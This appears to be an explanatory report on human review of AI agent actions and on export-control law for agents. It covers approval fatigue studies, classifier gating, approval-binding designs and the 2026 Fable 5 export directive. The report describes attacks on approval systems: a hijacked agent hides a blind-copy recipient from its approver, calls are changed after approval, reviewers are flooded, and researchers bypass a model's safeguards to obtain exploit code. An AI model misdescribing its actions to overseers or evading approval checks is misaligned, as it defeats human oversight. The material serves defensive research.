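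Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. That figure alone doesn't show that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in 1,000 were harmful. Users' settings are better evidence of how careful they are. Anthropic found that 62% had turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

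Anthropic's experiment is better evidence because it included requests that people should have refused. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands. They refused about 17% of those that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

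The automatic classifier described earlier blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers rejected only six that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands.

These numbers probably understate how careful people are with their own systems, because the testers had no code of their own at risk. The decline over a session could also partly reflect who reached the fiftieth prompt, since people who clicked quickly would get there sooner. The study supported Anthropic's decision to make its own classifier the default, so an independent replication would be valuable. Still, the true detection rate could be much higher than the measured 13.6% and remain well below 80%.

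People who are careful in other ways can still approve actions casually. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review than those who reported none (70% versus 43%). Developers working on safety-critical systems did so more often than others for six of seven types of action. Inspecting the exact changes to a file was associated with more care, perhaps because it gives people something concrete to check.

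The survey relies on developers' own reports, and an approval without close review may still be correct. Heavy users may also hear of more incidents and become more casual about approving actions, though the link between the two remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Participants' decisions depended on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fit the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. The researchers warn that permission systems should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. A system that learned from the manufacturer's reviewer, for example, might let drawings go to anyone.

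### Fewer prompts without better decisions

Yan's experiment tested whether people could avoid repeated prompts by writing rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages without being asked.

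One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and left the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, for the group to decide. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Outcome | Approve every action | Model screens first | User writes rules |
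|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The third group blocked the least overreach, mainly because its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the assistant's requests. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group. Yan concludes that participants expressed a preference without committing to a decision. Those who wrote rules reported no less control than the others, so feeling in control is poor evidence of being protected.

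The study does not show why the rule writers approved more. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to that group, so the comparison is not fully randomized. The label "overreach" is debatable, since most people in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad of it. Still, the result shows that reducing the number of prompts does not necessarily make people more careful with the ones that remain.

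### What the human-AI meta-analysis measured

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. To compare different tasks, the researchers used a standardized difference called Hedges' g:

g ≈ (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

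Human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). In tasks where they created something, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19) but not significantly different from zero.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination performed worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment the researchers discuss had both outcomes. The AI was right 73% of the time at detecting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people and 69% for the combination. The AI was also right 73% of the time at identifying birds, but people reached 81% and the combination 90%.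 The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) examined 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers, as of October 26, 2026. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may be wrong.

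These experiments did not test whether human approval makes agents less safe. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision, so they could replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A reviewer of agent actions can usually only veto them. If an action runs only when both a classifier and a person approve it, adding the person cannot let through a harmful action that the classifier would have stopped, provided the classifier stays equally strict. The person can still block legitimate work and may add very little protection, as in Anthropic's experiment.

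The experiments also measured average performance on a task, while a reviewer's job is to catch rare harmful requests. A reviewer may know something the agent does not, such as what the customer said on the phone last week. The meta-analysis is most relevant when a person can overrule a more accurate automated approver. A company considering this arrangement should first measure the accuracy of both on the same requests.

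Reviewers also need to learn from their mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and finds tentative signs that human–AI combinations did better when participants learned whether their answers were right. AI explanations were associated with better results when participants received this feedback and with worse results when they did not. These comparisons are between studies, so other differences could explain the findings. A reviewer who approves a drawing for the wrong customer may never find out. The manufacturer could provide feedback by planting requests it knows are improper, blocking them after the decision and telling the reviewer whether the decision was right. It could also use these requests to estimate how often reviewers catch improper ones.

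### When the summary differs from the operation

A careful reviewer can approve the wrong action if the agent writes the description in the approval request. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. An attacker has taken control of the agent, which adds a blind copy to another address. The approval request accurately describes the email to the boss but leaves out the copy.

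An accurate description isn't enough either if the call can change after approval. The person might approve a $10 payment to one account, and the agent might then change the account before the payment runs. Sigdel and Baral's enforcement algorithm leaves a similar gap.

The remedy has two parts. A trusted display builds what the reviewer reads from the call itself, and approval binding ties the approval to that exact call. The researchers built a system that works as follows:

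1. The agent sends its proposed call to a gateway on a separate machine that it cannot control.
2. The gateway converts the call into a standard description, E, which includes the tool, every argument and every recipient.
3. It computes a digest, H(E), a short code that in practice changes if anything in E changes.
4. It shows the user a card made from E on the user's phone. The card lists all recipients in its title, reveals hidden characters and labels any explanation from the agent as untrusted.
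5. If the user approves, the phone signs a message containing the digest and an identifier for this one approval.
6. The gateway checks the signature and runs the stored call once.

If the agent submits a different call, E′, under the same approval, the gateway runs nothing unless

H(E′) = H(E)

In the blind-copy example, the card's title would list both recipients. The approval also expires, so the agent cannot save it for later.

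Many common tools for building agents don't ensure that the action a reviewer approves is the one that runs. One study examined ten common tools and could test eight approval mechanisms for this. Three passed, one passed in part, and in the other four someone could change the action after approval. The study could test seven mechanisms for flooding, and none of them limited how many requests an agent could raise in one run.

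The researchers then attacked their own system and several weaker designs, using simulated people and 15 language models as approvers.

| Attack | Approver | Success against a weaker design | Success against the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the call after approval | Simulated person who may miss details | 100% | 0% |
| Describe a malicious action falsely | Simulated person who compares the display with the task | 54% | 3% |
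| Describe a malicious action falsely | Simulated person who believes the agent's text | 54% | 54% |
| Hide or disguise a harmful detail | 15 language models | 70% | 2% |
| Send many requests until one passes | Simulated person who may miss details | 100% | 45–60% |

Binding works however attentive the reviewer is, so it is more dependable than the trusted display, which helps only a reviewer who reads it. When the simulated person believed the agent's explanation, the card made no difference as long as it included that explanation. Removing the explanation cut the success rate to 5%. The language models did better, and including the explanation on the card made almost no difference to their results.

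The card also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests. In most of these refusals, the models cited placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of real message bodies. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. Approving on a phone gave no measurable benefit over a trusted display on the agent's own machine, because the researchers didn't test attacks on that display. A phone is still useful if an attacker might control the machine, or if someone later needs proof of who approved the action.

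The tests used simulated reviewers rather than people, and the researchers chose how often those reviewers would miss a detail. The results are therefore strong evidence that binding blocks substitution, but only weak evidence of how many false descriptions a tired reviewer would catch. A truthful card can also be uninformative, such as one that shows the exact command "python3 setup.py" but nothing about what the script does. For the manufacturer, the description would need to include a digest of the drawing as well as its name, or someone could replace the file after approval. The card would also have to display the drawing.

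### Does review mainly shift the blame?

Organizations want a human in the process partly because a person can answer for a decision in a way that an AI system cannot. An opinion piece on the Norwegian technology site Digi.no argues that reviewers often have responsibility without any real means of control. Agents act too fast and too often for continuous checking, and people tend to approve requests because the system is usually right. If a drawing reaches a weapons program, the log will contain the name of the reviewer who approved it in a few seconds, not the name of the manager who assigned 400 requests a day. The company may also relax its other checks because a person is supposedly reviewing each request.

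Digi.no cites the 2024 meta-analysis to support this objection, but the experiments it covers did not measure responsibility or control over agents. Anthropic's experiment supports the objection better, because a reviewer who catches only 5% of dangerous commands late in a session provides little protection but can still be blamed for the ones they miss.

The objection is strongest against routine approval. Suppose the manufacturer's reviewer handles two requests a week, each to send a drawing to a new foreign customer. The reviewer has an afternoon for each, an engineer's note on what the drawing shows and the authority to refuse. During a phone call, the customer cannot explain what the pump is for. A fixed rule would have missed this unless someone had written one about vague answers. Sending the drawing is also irreversible, so finding the problem a day later would not help.

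Some users already choose which agent actions to check themselves. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai describes using automatic approval for all of his own coding but checking each action himself when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him.

Making reviews rare is not enough, though. In Yan's experiment, the people who wrote rules received fewer prompts but approved more of the overreach they saw. A reviewer whose last 50 cases were all legitimate may also expect the next one to be. None of the studies above tested rare, well-prepared review of irreversible actions with real consequences, so the case for it rests mostly on the reviewer's access to outside information. That access is a good reason to have a person review a new foreign customer, but it doesn't justify counting on a detection rate of 80%. Responsibility should also depend on who controls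 the review. A reviewer with an afternoon and the right to refuse can fairly be held responsible for the decision, but a manager who allows only 72 seconds for a review should be responsible for the result.

### Article 14 and Singapore's framework

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems that the law classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action, but for remote biometric identification, two qualified people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

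These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that the EU has moved them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An agent that emails pump drawings is probably not high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 would not cover it even after those dates.

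Singapore's framework for AI agents, launched in January 2026, is voluntary and has no such dates. According to Digi.no, people approve actions at checkpoints reserved for critical and irreversible choices. Clear mandates and separate zones limit what an agent can do between checkpoints, and "watchdog" agents monitor its behavior and raise an alarm when it deviates.

Article 14 mostly concerns what an overseer must be able to do, while Singapore's framework also addresses when to involve one. The manufacturer could follow both by requiring approval before a drawing goes to a new customer and giving the reviewer the information and authority to refuse. But Article 14 sets no limit on how many requests a reviewer may handle and no minimum detection rate, so a company could give overseers every power it lists and still assign them 400 requests a day. Digi.no argues that Norway should require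 organizations to document that their control works, not just that a person is present. An organization could do this by recording the share of planted requests that a reviewer catches.

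## Export controls: when an AI action transfers controlled technology

Even with plenty of time to review a drawing, a reviewer has to know what would make its transfer unlawful. Export controls are laws that restrict sending goods, software and technical information to certain countries, people and uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most dual-use items. The rules apply to the pump manufacturer whether a clerk or an AI agent sends the drawing.

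### Item, destination, recipient and use

BIS's *Part 732*, which sets out the steps for using the EAR, lists five facts that determine an exporter's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The last fact matters because the rules may bar an exporter from selling anything to a customer who also finances or ships goods for a weapons project.

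Before answering these questions, the exporter has to establish that the EAR apply. Other agencies control some items, such as weapons and nuclear reactor parts. Most published information falls outside the EAR, as do the results of fundamental research. BIS's *Part 734* also excludes information that is not "technology", roughly the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. A brochure with the pump's price and weight would not count as technology, but a drawing with the dimensions and tolerances of its impeller might.

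The exporter then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 6A007 for gravity meters. The first digit gives the broad category, and the letter gives the type of item, with A for equipment, D for software and E for technology. A drawing is therefore classified separately from the machine it shows. An item subject to the EAR that matches no entry gets the label EAR99.

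The remaining steps for an export from the United States are as follows:

1. Read the reasons for control in the ECCN entry. For 6A007 they are national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism.
2. Find the destination in a table called the Country Chart. An X in the column for any of those reasons means the export requires a license.
3. If there is an X, look for a license exception and check that the transaction meets all its terms.
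4. Whatever the chart shows, check the recipient, the use and the other activities that the EAR prohibit.
5. If the transfer still requires a license, obtain one or do not send the item.

In simplified form, the result is:

license required = (X and not E) or P

X means that the chart has a mark for this item and destination, E means that a valid exception applies, and P means that the transfer involves a prohibited party, use or activity. P is outside the brackets because the exceptions generally cannot override it. P also covers Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, which have separate rules instead of entries in the chart.

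The company remains responsible for these answers when an agent provides them. BIS makes the exporter responsible for correct classification, and a mistake does not remove the duty to obtain a license. If an agent wrongly labels the drawing EAR99 and sends it, the company has still exported it without a license. An agent that enters the code for "No License Required" in the electronic filing for a shipment also legally certifies, on the company's behalf, that no license is necessary.

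### End users, end uses and "knowledge"

Part 744 of the EAR contains most of the controls on end users and end uses. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance* notes that these controls can apply to EAR99 items and to listed items that would otherwise need no license for the destination. A drawing that normally needs no license may therefore need one because of who will use it.

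Some of these controls apply to named organizations, including those on BIS's Entity List, and others apply to uses, such as missile development or certain military purposes. BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter, which states the transactions that need a license. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes these letters as confidential, so a program that takes its rules only from public lists will miss them. Someone at the company has to add the letter's requirements to the policy when it arrives.

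Many end-use controls depend on what the exporter knows. Under the EAR, an exporter who is aware of a high probability that a customer plans to build missiles has "knowledge" of that plan, even without being certain. Investigators can infer this awareness from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts.

This standard does not require the manufacturer to investigate every customer. Under BIS's guidance attached to Part 732, an exporter may normally rely on what the customer says, unless another rule expressly requires more. The exporter must inquire when there is a red flag, an abnormal circumstance that suggests the item may be going to an improper user, use or destination. BIS's examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer who declines routine installation, and a freight company listed as the final destination.

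After finding a red flag, the exporter asks about it and reconsiders all the information. If the answers explain the red flag, the transfer can go ahead. Otherwise, the exporter should either drop the transaction or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a license application. An exporter that proceeds anyway risks having had "knowledge" of a violation.

A company cannot protect itself by avoiding bad news. BIS calls this "self-blinding", and gives the example of telling salespeople to discourage customers from discussing the end use. An employee's knowledge can count as the company's, so companies need a way to get such information to a responsible official.

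The guidance covers employees and does not mention agents, but an agent can create the same problem. Suppose the manufacturer's agent reads a message from a customer saying that the pump is for a submarine. The agent then asks to send the drawing, but the decision point receives only a file name and an email address. The company has the information that should have stopped the transfer, but nobody has considered it. A court might well treat a system built to discard such messages as self-blinding.

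This requirement conflicts with withholding outside text from an approval classifier, as Claude Code's auto mode does to keep out hidden instructions. The manufacturer can meet the requirement and still guard against such instructions by letting incoming text trigger a review but not authorize a transfer. A message about submarines would then hold the drawing for review, but the words "this export is approved" would have no effect.

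### The rule on companies owned by listed parties

Checking a customer's name may not reveal who owns the customer. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains that a legally separate subsidiary has historically escaped Entity List restrictions if only its parent is on the list. BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extends the restrictions to any entity at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed entities (BIS, 2025).

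The rule is not currently in force. BIS suspended it for one year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through January 10, 2027. The rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again. National Law Review expects it to remain a bargaining tool in the trade talks, so it could be delayed again or return suddenly.

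If the rule comes back, a program could apply it by adding up the shares in each foreign company:

S(x) = sum of the shares of x held by listed parties and by companies already covered

A company is covered if listed parties and companies already found to be covered together own 50% or more of it. The program repeats the calculation until it finds no new covered companies. If two parties on the Entity List own 30% and 20% of a customer, their combined share is 50% and the rule covers the customer. If a listed party owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C, the rule covers both. B's full 50% share of C counts because B is itself covered, rather than the 25% obtained by multiplying the two shares.

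The arithmetic is easy, but the ownership records may be missing or false. The rule adds a red flag for an exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much. The exporter must resolve the question, obtain a license or confirm that an exception applies. Because the rule concerns ownership and not control, a listed party with 40% of the shares and most of the board seats would not trigger it, though the manufacturer would have good reason to look more closely.

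Ownership data is still useful during the suspension because the Treasury Department has its own 50% rule, now in effect, for companies owned by parties under blocking sanctions. A company whose agents schedule shipments for late January should have the system repeat the export check on the day of dispatch, because an approval from December may have relied on the suspension.

### How an agent can export without shipping anything

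BIS's definition of an export includes sending an item out of the United States "in any manner". Emailing the pump drawing from Ohio to a supplier in Germany is therefore an export, even if the supplier is the manufacturer's own subsidiary. The export may not need a license, but the manufacturer has to answer the same questions as it would for shipping a crate of pumps.

Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export, called a deemed export. The release can happen through a spoken or written exchange, or when the person inspects something that reveals the technology. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, written for university staff, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples.

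An agent is most likely to cause an accidental deemed export when it retrieves information. Suppose a German engineer, working in Ohio on a temporary visa, asks the company's agent how to machine the impeller. The engineer's own account cannot open the controlled drawing, but the agent's account can. If the agent displays the drawing or lists its tolerances, it can release the technology to a German national. A file-access rule that checks only the agent's account would permit either response, so the decision point also needs to check who will read the answer.

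It is less clear whether saving a file to a shared folder counts as a release. Harvard Law Review reports that a 2016 BIS rule distinguished actual release from "theoretical or potential access", which does not reveal the technology. On that view, if an agent saves a drawing to a folder in Ohio that the German engineer can open, the release happens only when the engineer reads the drawing. But if the folder automatically copies its contents to a laptop in Munich, the agent sends the drawing out of the country by saving it.

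Besides checking when a file is saved, the manufacturer has to either check each person who opens it or keep controlled drawings out of folders shared with anyone not allowed to see them. Sharing a password or decryption key also needs a check, because the EAR requires the same kind of authorization for this as for providing the technology itself, if the sender knows that an unauthorized release would result.

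Encryption software has stricter rules. Making some of it available for people abroad to download counts as an export unless the provider takes adequate precautions. For certain products, these precautions include checking the internet addresses of most foreign systems for signs of a government user, such as ".mil", and having each recipient acknowledge the export restrictions. BIS expressly allows the address check to be automatic.

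The EAR still apply after the drawing reaches the German subsidiary. If the subsidiary's agent shows it to an Indian colleague in Munich, that may be a deemed reexport to India. If the subsidiary passes it to another German company, the change of end user is an in-country transfer, which may also need authorization. The policy for an agent deployed in a foreign office therefore needs to include US rules as well as local ones.

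### People with more than one nationality

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control weapons and other defense articles on the US Munitions List. ITAR also has a deemed export rule, but with a different method for counting nationalities.

Under the EAR, a release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, it counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. If C is the set of countries of citizenship and R the set of countries of permanent residency, the countries to check are:

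EAR: the most recently acquired member of C or R

ITAR: C (past) ∪ C (present) ∪ R (present)

Suppose an engineer gave up Chinese citizenship when she became a Canadian citizen in 2015, gained permanent residency in Germany in 2022, and now works for a manufacturer in Ohio on a temporary visa. If she opens a drawing that falls under the EAR, the manufacturer checks the rules for Germany. If the drawing falls under the ITAR, the manufacturer has to consider China, Canada and Germany. Her former Chinese citizenship would probably prevent her from accessing the ITAR drawing, because US policy is generally to deny arms exports to China.

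Her position would change if she became a US permanent resident, because the deemed export rule does not apply to permanent residents or naturalized citizens (BIS, *Deemed Exports FAQs*).

Many staff directories have one field for nationality, which is not enough for either calculation because the EAR rule requires dates and the ITAR rule requires citizenships that the person may have given up decades ago. A trained member of staff can work out what each engineer may receive and record only the result for the decision point to look up. This keeps sensitive personal data out of the agent's context.

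Under the EAR, a foreign company that meets certain conditions may share technology it lawfully holds with regular employees of other nationalities. One set of conditions requires the company to screen employees for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, including regular travel, business relationships and "continued demonstrated allegiance". This screening needs a person to judge allegiance, even if a program counts the trips in a travel log.

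The ITAR also treat performing a defense service for a foreign person as an export, and such a service can include helping to design or repair a defense article. An agent that talks a foreign navy's engineer through repairing a torpedo's pump might therefore need authorization even if it never opens a controlled file. A check that looks only for outgoing documents would not stop the agent.

### What the encryption provision exempts

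Companies often store files on servers abroad, and the EAR do not treat every such copy as an export. BIS exempts sending or storing technology and software that meets four conditions:

- The material is unclassified, in the sense of government secrecy.
- End-to-end encryption protects it.
- The encryption meets the US standard FIPS 140-2 or its successors, or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores the material in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data that merely passes through on the internet does not count as stored.

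End-to-end encryption means the data stays unreadable between the sender and the intended recipient, and no third party receives the means to decrypt it. The manufacturer could keep an encrypted backup of its drawings in Ireland under this provision, as long as the Irish hosting company has no key.

The exemption is much less useful once an AI model has to process the drawing. If the manufacturer sends the drawing to a model on a foreign server, the server has to decrypt it before the model can process it, so an encrypted connection protects the file only in transit. The manufacturer would then have to treat the transfer like any other transmission abroad. Using a model in the United States avoids sending the file abroad, but foreign staff at the provider must not be able to see the drawing.

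Encryption also doesn't change whether a recipient is authorized. If a manufacturer sends a German supplier an encrypted drawing and its key, the supplier can read the technology, so the manufacturer needs the same authorization as for an ordinary email. The four conditions come from the EAR, and a company with defense drawings has to check the ITAR's own provision.

### The EU's Regulation 2021/821

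The European Union's main law on dual-use exports, Regulation 2021/821, also starts from a list of controlled items. That list shares much of the US list's numbering, so an exporter familiar with one can use the other. Member state authorities issue most of the licenses.

The EU regulation defines exports to include emailing technology to a destination outside the EU and making it available electronically to people outside the EU. A drawing in a shared folder could become an export sooner than under the US approach, because the regulation does not require anyone to have read it.

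Nationality matters less under EU law, which has no general equivalent of the deemed export. Showing a drawing to an Indian colleague who lives and works in Munich is therefore not an export to India, though US rules still apply to the drawing if it came from the United States. The EU regulation does control some technical assistance to people from outside the EU who are there temporarily, when the assistance relates to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

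The catch-all clause, Article 4, covers items that are not on the list. An exporter needs authorization if the authorities have informed it that an item is or may be intended for:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them;
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo;
- use as a part of military goods that someone has exported from an EU country without authorization.

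An exporter that learns of such a use on its own must notify the authorities, who decide whether the export needs a license. Member states can extend this duty to exporters that only have grounds to suspect such a use. A separate clause covers unlisted surveillance tools that may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations.

Part 744 works differently, because an exporter that knows of a prohibited use must itself obtain a license or stop. Under both laws, the enforcement point should hold an agent's transfer while a person with export training decides whether to contact the authorities.

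### What software can check and what it cannot

Software is well suited to questions with a recorded answer. The right-hand column of the table below lists the questions that existing records don't settle.

| Question | Software can check | A trained person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| What is the item? | Whether this version of the file has a classification | New, changed or ambiguous items |
| Where is it going? | The country against the current chart | Signs that the recipient will send it on |
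| Who receives it? | Names on government lists, recorded ownership | Close matches, hidden owners |
| What will they do with it? | Whether a signed statement exists and fits the order | Whether the explanation is believable |
| Is there a license? | Parties, quantity, destination and expiry date | Whether an unusual transaction meets the conditions |
| Can this colleague see it? | Recorded permission for this technology | Incomplete histories, foreign contacts |

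The US government already automates some of these checks. When an exporter files shipment data, the government's system generally rejects a filing whose classification or destination conflicts with the license exception claimed. A filing can still pass with the wrong classification if its entries are consistent with each other.

Even a simple lookup fails if the rules are out of date. In April 2026 the EAR still contained a classification for AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS removed it on November 19. A decision point still using the April text after that date would have applied a control that no longer existed and missed the new license requirements for advanced chips that the same rule introduced.

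Software can also check for some red flags. It can detect that the final address belongs to a freight company, or compare an order for spare parts with the number of machines in the destination country. BIS gives the example of an order with enough parts to service 100 military or space items in a country known to have only two. Software can also compare a new customer's managers with those of a company on the Entity List. But BIS says its examples are not exhaustive, so finding none of them does not prove that a transaction is ordinary. A buyer who sounds evasive about the pump's purpose may raise suspicion without using any phrase that a program could search for.

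National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a newer control on chips for foreign data centers. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data center checks its own customers. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, that is a red flag. Software can detect a missing document, but a person has to decide whether the reason it is missing is innocent.

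In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose using language models for much of the document review in chip exports. The review would compare the parties, quantities and destinations across licenses, invoices and shipping records. They also recommend software that searches company filings for hidden links to restricted parties. They rate these customer checks as moderately effective, and checks of export documents or of a customer's line of business as weak. The ratings are their judgments and do not measure how often a model classifies an item or screens a party correctly.

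Documents can also match because someone forged them all. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment alleging that smugglers sent servers to China, then showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers. A model could have reviewed the paperwork perfectly and still approved the shipment. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat document checks as useful mainly against less sophisticated offenders.

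A company that wants a model to classify drawings should test it on items whose correct classification it already knows. BIS must classify an item on request, so the company's past requests can supply some of the answers. The company should separately measure how often the model labels a controlled item EAR99, because this error leads to an unlicensed export. If the model makes no such error on 100 controlled drawings, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would mislabel about 60 of the next 2,000 controlled drawings. For party screening, the test should include misspelled and transliterated names and companies with listed owners, because these are harder to catch than exact matches.

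The hardest item to classify is one the agent has just created. A drawing in the archive may have a classification on file, but a summary, a redrawn version or a new design does not. Any of these is still controlled if it contains the controlled technology. The system can partly address this by tracking which files the agent used and giving the output the strictest classification among them until a person reviews it.

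Controls on files do not help if the model produces a design without opening a controlled file. A Harvard Law Review essay discusses a theory, raised by law professor Alan Rozenshtein, that an individual output could be controlled "technology" if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. The essay treats this as a separate question from whether using a model is an export. On Rozenshtein's theory, an agent that designs a better impeller for a foreign customer might create and export controlled technology in the same message. The design would not be on any list or covered by any license, so an engineer and an export specialist would have to examine it before the agent sends it.

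## Remote access: whether using a model or a data center is an export

In June 2026 the US government claimed that a foreign person who merely uses an AI model receives an export of the model itself. This is broader than treating a pump design as an export when an agent gives it to a foreign customer, because that customer actually has the design afterwards. On the government's view, a provider has to know each user's nationality before it answers a prompt on any subject.

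### Eighteen days in June

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released two versions of the same model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a license to export or transfer either model to any country, or to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so the only sure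 way to comply was to refuse every request, and it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

Commerce acted after the government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the government's position. He said that the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

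Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that exposed minor, previously known flaws. It later reported that, in its own tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model tested could produce the same exploit demonstration.

On June 26, Lutnick dropped the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore became available again first. A likely reason is that Commerce could name Mythos 5's users, while anyone could sign up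 for Fable 5.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 the next day.

### What changed before the controls ended

Anthropic says it trained a new safety classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. If those tests are right, the classifier blocked the reported technique on Fable 5 but did little to keep that particular capability from users.

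In the June 30 letter, Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments and a new evaluation of the risk of diversion as the basis for lifting the controls. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Commerce reserved the right to reinstate the license requirement if Anthropic fails to do these things or if circumstances change. On X, Lutnick described the work with Anthropic as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). None of these statements contains a test that another developer could apply to its own model.

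On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for attorneys, sued the government in Washington over the directive. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada, who lost access to the models. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and planned to seek a preliminary order against its enforcement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claims in its complaint that it has a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

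There is no reported ruling in the case. The government can argue that nothing remains to decide, since it withdrew the directive a week after Legion sued. Legion can answer that Commerce has kept the power to impose it again.

### The government's argument in three premises

Commerce has not defended its legal position in detail in public, but the terms of the letter imply an argument like this:

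1. The models are technology or software that the EAR control.
2. Giving someone access to a model releases it to that person.
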